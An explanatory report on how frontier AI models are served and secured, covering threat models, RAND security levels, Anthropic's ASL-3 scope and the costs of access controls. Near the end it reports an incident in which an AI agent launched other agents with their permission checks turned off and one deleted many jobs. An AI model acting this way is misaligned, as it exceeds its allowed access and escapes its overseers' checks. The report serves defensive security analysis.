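# Securing the Infrastructure That Serves Frontier AI Models, and Who Pays for It

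## How a frontier model is served and what has to be protected

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run theirs in data centres and sell access over the internet. A customer sends text, the model produces an answer, and the customer pays according to the length of both. Engineers call running a model this way inference, or serving. Securing it means keeping thieves, spies and saboteurs away from machines that must accept requests from anyone with an account. This protection takes computing capacity and staff time and can slow answers, and either the company or its customers must bear that burden.

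Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion and the estimated share that went to serving customers at less than a third, or under $3 billion. AI companies rarely publish more detailed figures. Outsiders learn about the cost of security from measurements on test systems, companies' own statements and illustrative arithmetic, which deserve different amounts of trust.

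### The path of a request

Suppose a customer's program sends a contract to an AI company's application programming interface (API), the address at which outside software can submit requests, and asks a model to summarise it. The message travels over an encrypted connection and carries a key that identifies the account. A gateway at the edge of the company's network decrypts the message, checks the key and the account's usage limits, and passes the request to a router, which picks a group of machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering account of faults in August and September 2025, describes this routing in a real service. Anthropic sends requests with very long inputs to a separate pool of servers, and its routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to return to the server that handled the first one.

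At the chosen servers, a scheduler queues the request and software splits the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, gives a ratio of about four tokens to three words, so a 6,000-word contract becomes about 8,000 tokens.

The model turns those tokens into an answer by converting them to numbers and multiplying these by its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At two bytes each, a trillion weights fill two terabytes. No single accelerator (a graphics processor, or GPU, or another chip built for this arithmetic) holds that much, and Anthropic spreads each of its models over "tens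 of chips or more". Every request therefore passes through a group of chips, each holding part of the model.

The computation has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips process all 8,000 tokens of the prompt together and produce the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, they produce the rest one at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one at random from the likely candidates, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer. A summary of 500 tokens takes one prefill and 499 decode steps. The server turns the tokens back into text and sends it through the gateway, usually while the model is still producing the rest.

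The model uses all the earlier tokens to choose the next one. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines how much that token matters to a later one, and the value is what it then contributes. Recomputing these lists at every step would be very wasteful, so the server stores them in the KV cache, which grows with each new token. Providers often keep the cache after the answer is finished. *CALVO* (2026) describes this practice, called prefix caching. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as the same contract followed by a different question, the server reuses the stored results and skips most of the prefill. Sticky routing makes this reuse easier by sending the follow-up to the server that already holds the cache. For security purposes, the KV cache is the customer's text in another form and needs the same protection.

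### Batching, latency and throughput

Prefill gives the chips thousands of tokens to process at once, so its speed is limited by how fast they can do arithmetic. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that at every step of decode, the chips reread the weights and the KV cache but do relatively little computation with them, so they spend most of the step waiting for memory. Once a chip has fetched the weights for one customer's token, it can apply them to forty other customers' tokens in little extra time, so the server batches requests and advances them together, one token each per step. Current systems use continuous batching, in which a request joins the batch when there is room and leaves as soon as its own answer is complete. Batching puts text from dozens of unrelated customers in the memory of the same chips at the same time.

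*LLM-Emu* (2026) gives the standard measures. Time to first token is the time from when the server receives a request to the first token of the answer, including queueing and prefill. Time per output token is the average interval between tokens after that. Together they make up latency, the time the customer waits. Throughput is the number of tokens a machine or fleet generates per second across all customers.

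Larger batches increase throughput but also latency, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each decode step takes 20 milliseconds to read the weights, plus half a millisecond for each request in the batch. A step with *b* requests then takes 20 + 0.5*b* milliseconds and produces *b* tokens.

| Requests in the batch | Time per output token | Time to write 500 tokens | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
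| 1 | 20.5 ms | about 10 s | 49 tokens/s |
| 10 | 25 ms | 12.5 s | 400 tokens/s |
| 40 | 40 ms | 20 s | 1,000 tokens/s |
| 160 | 100 ms | 50 s | 1,600 tokens/s |

Increasing the batch from one request to forty doubles the customer's wait and multiplies the output by twenty. Going from forty to 160 multiplies the wait by another two and a half for only 60% more output, and no batch size would get past 2,000 tokens a second. Real systems are more complicated. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) notes that longer texts also lengthen each step, because the chips have more cache to read. The operator still wants large batches, because the machines cost the same per hour at any batch size, but each customer would prefer a small one.

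Maximum throughput is therefore a poor guide to how much a service can sell. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) also reports goodput, the rate of completed requests that meet set targets for both the first token and the gap between later ones. The distinction matters a good deal for the cost of security. Suppose the company in the example has promised its customers no more than 40 milliseconds per token, and then installs a control that adds 4 milliseconds, or a tenth, to every step. If it keeps forty requests in the batch, it breaks that promise. To meet the target, it must cut the batch to 32, which reduces throughput by a fifth, from 1,000 tokens a second to 800.

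### The three things at risk

The weights are the most valuable target because producing them takes enormous computing power, data and expertise, and a thief who copies them needs none of that. For two older models, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million (OpenAI's GPT-4) and nearly $200 million (Google's Gemini Ultra), compared with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the computation, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from them. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that whoever steals the weights can remove the developer's safety training. Thiergart also warns about the theft of algorithmic secrets, which may be only a few lines of code, and RAND (2026) has since extended its framework to cover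 them. Those secrets are mainly a problem for research departments, while the weights are most exposed in the serving fleet.

The company also has to protect customers' data: prompts, answers, the KV cache and any logs it keeps. Customers send in medical records, source code and unpublished accounts, and many want neither the model's developer nor the cloud company to be able to read them. Restricting access can make bugs harder to fix, even when it doesn't slow anything down. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls kept its own engineers from looking at the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

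The integrity of the outputs also has to be protected, meaning that each answer should come unaltered from the intended model. The same faults are the best public illustration of how this can fail, although bugs caused them, not attackers. One error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the answers. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests when it began on 5 August and, after a routine change in load balancing, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September. Its regular evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If accidental damage on this scale can go undiagnosed for weeks, deliberate and subtler tampering could presumably last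 longer. Integrity has been studied less than theft, and RAND calls it important but leaves it out of scope.

### Why serving is harder to protect than storage

A company has to run its model to sell access to it. If it only wanted to keep the weights safe, it could encrypt one copy, put the disk in a vault and store the key somewhere else.

Serving a frontier model requires many copies of its weights. If one group of chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, as in the example, a service that sells a million tokens a second needs a thousand groups, each with a full set of weights in memory. These groups are in different buildings and often use different makes of chip. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each type of chip needs its own software, which Anthropic also has to secure. RAND lists extra, less well guarded copies of the weights among an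 attacker's possible routes. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some developers still had weights on researchers' laptops.

The weights must also be readable while they are in use because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they judge it not yet mature enough for models of this size and speed. The practical alternative is hardware that decrypts the data only inside an isolated part of the machine, though the data is still unencrypted there.

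Text from any paying customer reaches software that runs beside the weights, and a flaw in that software might let a carefully built prompt execute code. RAND lists this as an attack route and notes that the need for constant online availability limits how far a company can isolate a commercial model. The strictest isolation may be incompatible with serving a model. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can withstand, and SL5 is for a system that a leading state has made a priority target. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, considers it an open question whether inference can continue at all at that level.

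Model weights are hard to move unnoticed because they are so large. Two terabytes of weights is as much data as a billion 500-token answers, at about two kilobytes each.

### Whose machines they are

A single company rarely owns everything, though the discussion so far has assumed that it does. The hosting arrangement determines who can install a given control and who pays for it first.

Most frontier developers rent at least part of their computing capacity. Anthropic, for example, gets its computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and uses its own software to decide which work runs on which supplier's chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). On rented machines, the developer operates the model, but the supplier controls the building, the hardware and the lowest layers of software. The supplier may also be a competitor. Anthropic warns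 in its stock market prospectus that its cloud suppliers, which build competing AI products, could learn about its business from how it uses their machines.

A developer would have more control with its own data centres, but other companies may still run them. Under the plan that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, outside partners will secure the sites and the power and manage the facilities, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years. This reduces Anthropic's dependence on competitors, but another company's staff will still have physical access to the machines.

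Custody shifts much further when a cloud provider resells the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells many developers' models through Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's inference software into accounts that AWS alone operates, and that the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and answers. This keeps customers' data private from the developer but requires the developer to trust AWS with the model. However, AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which AWS keeps customers' data and shares it with the developer, and certain models are available only to customers who accept that setting.

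The company that bills the customer does not always operate the service. Customers of Microsoft's Foundry service pay for Claude through Microsoft's Azure marketplace, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates both available versions, one on Azure's machines and one on its own infrastructure. Who operates the service also affects how quickly it gets fixes. Anthropic's routing fix of 4 September 2025 had reached its own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, but it was still being rolled out on Bedrock when Anthropic published its account. A security patch might well be delayed in the same way.

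## Deciding which attackers to defend against

How much a provider spends on security depends largely on whom it wants to keep out. Strong passwords and prompt software updates stop most amateurs, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more. Security staff therefore begin with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want and how they could get it.

### From a threat to a list of controls

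Anthropic published its reasoning when it introduced ASL-3, a set of security and deployment protections, in May 2025. It listed the attackers it meant to stop, chose the model weights as the asset to protect, and identified six routes of attack: employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion, cloud systems, expanding limited access, and removing data. A real theft would combine several of these. An attacker might steal an employee's password with a fake login page, use the account to gain broader permissions, and copy the weights to an outside server. Anthropic's controls cover each stage, from lists of approved software on laptops to a cap on how much data can leave the network. It reports more than 100 new controls and says 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks at the time.

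RAND (2024) offers a more general method, based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them.

| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws with a patch the victim has not installed; reported flaws without a full patch; individual zero-days; a ready supply of zero-days |
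| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; expanding existing access |
| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; coding errors; secret material that breaks a protocol |
| Going around the main defences (3) | Misconfiguration; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software; sabotage of its supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; distillation |
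| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reaching networks with no outside connection; side channels; wiretaps |
| Physical access (7) | Direct access to machines; planted portable devices; devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; defeating hardware protections; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | Equipment and services; outside code; vendors with access to information |
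| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; pressure through an organisation; access the company itself approved |

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A side channel leaks information through physical traces, such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Model extraction reconstructs weights from a model's answers, while distillation uses the answers to train an imitation. Anyone with a customer account can attempt extraction, distillation or a prompt that causes code to run, so a company faces these attacks as soon as it starts selling access. Locking down the machines doesn't prevent distillation, because distillation doesn't require access to the weights.

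To decide which controls each security level needs, RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each attack vector is for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND then assigned the control against each vector to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1. For example, if wiretapping scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates but 3 for a state's routine operations (these scores are invented), protection against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. RAND adjusted the resulting lists by hand, mainly so that one failed control would not expose everything.

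| Level | Attackers a system can likely stop | What the level adds for a serving system |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A cloud provider's physical security; best-effort encryption of the weights; multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only; encryption in transit; a key management system; tracking of every copy; a secret prefix before each customer's prompt |
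| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines for weights; a narrow interface that hinders copying; approval by several people; screening of queries; limits on inferences per credential |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Measures against attacks that only states can carry out |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Candidates include physical limits on bandwidth, hardware that holds the weights and only answers requests, and isolated networks |

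Most of SL1 and SL2 is ordinary good practice and barely affects customers, apart from the few extra tokens in the secret prefix. SL3 is the first level that interferes with customers' traffic, by screening what they send and limiting how much they can ask. It is also the first to cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

The lower levels are better supported than the upper ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states, whose operations mostly stay secret. RAND suspects that its scores understate the threat because of this secrecy. Each score also describes a single attempt, while a commercial service attracts many. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts will succeed. Attackers also don't stay in their classes. Anthropic's *Threat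 Intelligence Report* (2026) warns that AI lets attackers work faster and across more targets with fewer resources.

### Who falls inside ASL-3

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and defines "most".

| | Inside the scope of ASL-3 | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state outsiders | Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attacks from zero-days |
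| States | Broad, untargeted campaigns | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Insiders | Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it; anyone a state has compromised |

The employees best placed to steal the weights are therefore outside the scope. Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic says ASL-3 exists mainly to keep large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to build chemical or biological weapons. It adds that a trick that lets anyone bypass the model's safeguards is more likely to lead to this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

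That reasoning is sound for a malicious employee acting alone. It is weaker for outsiders because, as one commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out, criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account. A company unprepared for a hostile engineer may therefore struggle against a gang using an engineer's laptop. ASL-3 covers much the same outsiders as SL3 on RAND's scale, but fewer insiders.

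The scope has changed little since. Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks, and says no frontier developer can currently stop them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because new computing suppliers vary in how mature their security is, and because every obstacle to misusing or distilling a model through the API makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

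### What companies promise and what the law requires

Until February 2026, Anthropic tied each level of capability to required protections and promised to pause training if it lacked them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends security roughly at SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to this alone, because if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

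The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will involve, considers even SL4 too weak. The commenter says it would stop a state's routine attacks but not its top-priority ones, and that the weights of a transformative model would surely be a top priority.

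The timetable is also tight. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a broad hardening of its internal systems by 1 July 2027, but only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements. The models could therefore reach the point at which Anthropic recommends SL4 some months before it finishes this work, which it doesn't claim will achieve SL4.

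Legislators have mostly left the choice of attackers to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The statute sets no security level, and developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for their infrastructure. Its voluntary code of practice comes closest to a threat model, since companies that sign it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic (2026) has proposed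 a broader reporting rule for the United States, under which any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if it hadn't hurt anyone.

### Partner staff who can reach the machines

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would join Amazon and Google in hosting Claude. The same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued on the site that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which commits it to defending against corporate espionage teams. A senior executive at a hosting company could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights. Habryka argued that a competent team could then extract them, because ordinary data centres lack most of the protections that Anthropic and Pattern Labs recommend in their paper on confidential inference. He estimated only about a 6% chance that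 any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, but Anthropic's commitment applies whether or not such a team is motivated to attack.

Two Anthropic employees replied in the comments. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections apply in every environment where Claude runs, including partners' clouds, and that the company had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky argued that the scenario was out of scope, because people at a partner who have access to the weights are sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that such espionage teams exist or that executives would approve the theft.

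Habryka answered that almost everyone reads "insiders" as Anthropic's own staff, and that the wider reading would exempt perhaps two or three thousand people. Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights". This important concession put partner staff who can reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights back in scope. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them too, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

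The remaining disagreement was about hardware. Another commenter described Amazon's Nitro system, which has no mechanism for any employee to read a customer's data, and quoted a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in it. The commenter argued that standing next to a server is very different from being able to read its memory. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections.

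Habryka has the stronger case on the wording, since even Karnofsky ended up with a reading that the text doesn't state. It is much less clear whether the weights are exposed. NCC Group's review is real evidence, but it covers Amazon's design, not Google's or Microsoft's. Anthropic requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests. These should stop a rogue technician, but they offer less assurance against an executive whose own staff run them.

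### Whether strong security is worth attempting

Some people in the field think that no AI company can keep out a leading state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (early 2025) disagrees but first sets out their case at length. Attackers need to succeed only once and have many ways in. They can also spend heavily. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. RAND adds that a state can reuse tools it has already built, so its next attack costs far less than its first.

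The biggest drawback of strong security for the defender is that it slows research. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can help improve the model, and if teams may not share ideas, fewer people work on each problem. Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor. A measure that slowed research by half would therefore be untenable, as would one that drove researchers to a competitor. Requiring security clearances would exclude the many non-citizens American companies depend on. A theft that stays secret may also do the company no harm, even if it harms national security. A determined rival might not need the weights, because it could distil the model or hire people who know how to build one.

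Habryka suggests that weak security might do some good. A company that expects competitors to steal its model may hesitate to spend $100 billion on training it, which would slow the race. Rival governments could also inspect stolen weights for threats to themselves, though Habryka calls such inspection a terrible substitute for proper auditing. Relying on theft would also give the model to whoever was best at stealing it.

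Brundage proposes concentrating protection on the weights, because he expects most algorithmic ideas to leak. Those ideas fit in a sentence, and people can carry them out in their heads. Weights are far too large for that, and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly, because customers and most researchers only need the model's answers. Engineers could therefore keep the weights in something like a vault, with a slot wide enough for requests and answers but too narrow for the weights. Brundage wants to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. He points out that the organisations that vouch for websites' identities routinely protect private keys worth billions of dollars while the whole internet relies on those keys. Governments could pay for some of the research, and companies could share designs so that none has to bear the full cost alone.

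The comparison with keys is only partly convincing. A private key can stay inside one specialised device, but a serving company needs its weights on thousands of chips. Brundage acknowledges that the confidential computing available when he wrote could not handle production-size models. In 2024 RAND judged it "currently not feasible" to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Brundage shows that the goal is plausible and worth funding, but he does not show that anyone has reached it.

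Later evidence is mixed but slightly favors his view. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolation "in the near future". It has not published a figure for the reduction, and it put little work into the physical security such a site would need.

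### A worked choice between two providers

Suppose one provider serves a frontier model that it trained itself, and another serves a model whose weights anyone can download. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model, so theft of the weights matters only to the frontier provider. Both handle customers' contracts and medical records, and both have to make sure nobody alters the model they run, though the open-weight provider can compare its copy with the public original.

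Each now considers three security programmes. All the figures are invented, and all are per year except the loss from an incident.

| Programme | Loss from one incident | Chance without and with the programme | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep criminals and corporate spies from the weights | $2 billion (frontier); none (open) | 2%, 0.5% | $30 million (frontier); none (open) | $20 million |
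| Protect customers' data | $200 million (both) | 3%, 1% | $4 million (both) | $2 million |
| Keep a determined state from the weights | $2 billion (frontier); none (open) | 5%, 3% | $40 million (frontier); none (open) | $150 million |

The open-weight provider should buy only the protection for customers' data. The frontier provider should buy that and the defence against criminals and corporate spies, which together bring it close to SL3. It should not buy the defence against states, which costs almost four times what it saves.

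That last decision changes if the theft would also hurt outsiders. Suppose a hostile state could use the stolen model to do $10 billion of damage to people who are neither the provider's shareholders nor its customers. Reducing the chance of theft by two percentage points is then worth $240 million a year to everyone together, well above the programme's cost. The provider still receives only $40 million of that benefit, so if it paid the full cost itself, it would be $110 million a year worse off than if it did nothing.

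## Restricting who and what can reach the weights

A thief who wants to copy the weights needs control of an account or program that can read them. Access controls reduce the number of these accounts and programs and make each one harder to take over. They make up much of what a provider buys to defend against criminals and corporate spies. Most are established measures, and Anthropic notes that many of its own follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations.

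These controls barely slow a service because a serving machine rarely needs to load the weights. It copies them from storage into the chips' memory when it starts, and can then answer requests for days. If a group of chips restarts once a week and a new security check adds a minute to each restart, the group loses one minute in 10,080, or about 0.01% of its output. The controls are a greater burden on the engineers who maintain the machines, because they have to work with them every day.

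### Removing standing access

Standing access is permission that stays in force even when no one is using it. Removing it comes first because whoever steals a password gets all the access that password gives. Suppose 200 engineers can read the weights at any hour, but each needs them for only two hours a week. If permission lasts only as long as the work, two or three accounts on average will have access at any moment, and a stolen password usually won't let the thief read the weights.

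Programs also have accounts, called service accounts, for jobs such as making backups. These are harder to clean up because removing a permission that a program still needs can break something, while leaving an unneeded one has no visible effect. As a result, forgotten accounts outlive the projects that created them. Service account passwords are also often in configuration files, where an intruder can find them. A careful operator looks for accounts idle for months, disables each one for a while, and deletes it if nothing fails.

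The serving software's account needs standing access to the weights, because a machine that crashes at night must reload the model without waiting for a person. The operator can still restrict where that account works, so that a thief can't use its credentials from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes rules that reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

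These controls may not cover credentials held by outside companies. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key let them query several models, but not copy the weights. One of the models, Mythos Preview, remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

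### Requiring a second person

Two-person approval protects the weights from an attacker who has taken over one employee's account and from an employee who tries to steal them alone. It does not apply to customers' requests to the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a procedure in which an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission then expires automatically.

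Two employees who conspire can defeat an approval requirement, and so can an approver who isn't paying attention. Anthropic has employees approve commands before its coding agent runs them, and it found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. The likely reason is that nearly every command is harmless, so people stop being careful. A colleague who has approved fifty genuine requests for the weights may well approve the fifty-first without checking it carefully. Approval therefore works best when few jobs require direct access to the weights.

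Waiting for approval matters most during an outage, when the engineer who can fix the fault may have to wake someone to get it. Companies therefore often keep an emergency account that bypasses approval. Because this is the account an attacker would most want, any use of it should alert several people immediately and trigger a review afterwards.

Without one, an engineer may have to wait for approval before fixing an outage. If that wait keeps fifty of the thousand groups of chips in the earlier example down for an extra twenty minutes, and each group produces 1,000 tokens a second, the service loses 60 million tokens, or about 0.002% of a month's output. This barely changes average output, but some customers may go without service for twenty minutes longer.

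### Protecting logins and laptops

A hardware login key is a small device that proves its owner's identity by signing a one-time message. It ties each credential to the address of one website. An employee who follows a link to a fake login page might type in a password and a texted code, but the key has no credential for the fake address, so it gives the attacker nothing useful.

The key protects only the login. Afterwards the browser holds a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in, and an intruder who copies it can skip the login. Anthropic limits the damage by requiring privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour and by accepting only devices that it manages. Logging in eight times a day, at fifteen seconds each, takes an engineer two minutes. Replacing lost keys creates another weakness, because an attacker may persuade the help desk to issue a replacement.

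Malicious software on an approved laptop can act after the laptop's owner has logged in. Binary allowlisting counters this by letting only approved programs start. Anthropic uses it on employees' devices, together with software that looks for suspicious behaviour, and says the combination blocks less sophisticated malware. An attacker can still exploit a flaw in an approved program or use one to run a malicious script. Allowlisting is harder to apply to software engineers because they regularly build new programs that aren't on the list, but exempting them would leave the laptops most worth attacking without this protection.

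An operator can apply the same rule to the serving machines. The check happens when a program starts, and the serving program may run for days, so the check has almost no effect on tokens per second.

### Reviewing and signing code changes

An attacker who can't reach the weights may try to alter the software that can. A few extra lines in the serving program could copy the weights using the program's existing access. For the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change, additional reviews of some changes, and a designated team to own each critical part. Its build system also verifies signatures, which makes it harder to tamper with a program between review and installation.

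A signature shows who submitted a change and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the change is harmless. A reviewer may miss a well-disguised flaw. Software from outside suppliers adds risk because it can contain changes that nobody at the company has read.

The main drawback of having a second engineer review each change is slower releases. If a team makes twenty changes a week and each review takes half an hour, the team spends ten hours a week on reviews, or a quarter of one person's time. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes and says its measures don't significantly reduce engineering speed, but it gives no figures.

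Code review is hardest to maintain during urgent repairs. Skipping it restores service sooner but lets unchecked code run beside the weights. Teams can often avoid this tradeoff by returning to the last approved version, but not when that version contains the security flaw they need to fix.

### Making services prove their identity

Checks between services affect live requests, which pass through the gateway, router and scheduler on their way to the chips. If these services trust any connection from inside the network, an intruder who takes over one minor machine can pose as a serving machine and request the weights from the storage system. Mutual authentication requires two services to present certificates, which are digital proofs of identity, to each other before they exchange data. Rules then limit which services each one may contact, so a hijacked billing service can't fetch the weights.

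The extra delay is tiny because services exchange certificates when they open a connection and then keep it open. If the exchange takes two milliseconds and the connection carries a thousand requests, it adds an average of two microseconds per request, compared with about 20 seconds to write a 500-token answer in the earlier example.

Certificates expire, and if nobody renews one in time, healthy services reject each other's connections and customers lose access. Operators can automate renewal, but an engineer facing such an outage may switch the checks off and forget to restore them. Mutual authentication also can't distinguish a hijacked service from a healthy one. An intruder who takes over the serving program with a carefully built prompt has its valid certificate and access to the weights already in memory. Only the isolation around that program and limits on outgoing data would then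 hinder theft of the weights.

### Watching the host machines

Monitoring software on each server records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. It is meant to catch an intruder who gets past the other controls, for example when an unfamiliar program starts reading the weights. It runs on the server's ordinary processors, not the accelerators, but could still slow the service by delaying the processor that feeds data to the accelerators. If it added 0.2 milliseconds to each 40-millisecond step in the earlier example, throughput would fall from 1,000 tokens a second to 995.

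Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem than speed. The clearest public examples come from Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI models, not its servers, but the same mistakes are possible in both. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record that could confirm this.

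In another case, a setting that exempted contractors from filters against biological weapons also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people worked under that exemption for eleven months. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. An exemption is much safer if it expires by default and leaves logging on.

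Outsiders can't tell how many such gaps there are in the protection of the weights. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. In August 2026 it listed ten controls that protect its weights. Six of them had caveats, but Anthropic didn't disclose what the caveats were or which controls they applied to.

### Anthropic's hardening effort of 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen these defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using more autonomous agents than the existing access and monitoring systems could handle. The company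 was also adding infrastructure so quickly that a security operation of fixed size would have fallen behind.

Anthropic lists six results:

| What changed | What it makes harder for an intruder |
|---|---|
| Fewer people and programs have standing access to systems with weights or customers' data | Profiting from a stolen credential |
| Computing clusters block outbound traffic by default | Sending data out |
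| Internal services must verify each other's identity | Posing as a trusted service |
| Anthropic retired old configurations and shared internal services | Getting in through a neglected system or moving between systems |
| Workloads run in more tightly isolated environments | Breaking out of one compromised workload |
| Monitoring covers more of what happens on host machines | Staying unnoticed |

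Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards good results) to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic does not say what the criteria were.

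If all 150 engineers stayed for twelve weeks, they contributed 1,800 weeks of work, or about 35 person-years. This estimate is rough because teams returned at different times and it excludes the researchers and the existing security staff. It also excludes the revenue that the postponed features might have earned, which could exceed the engineers' pay.

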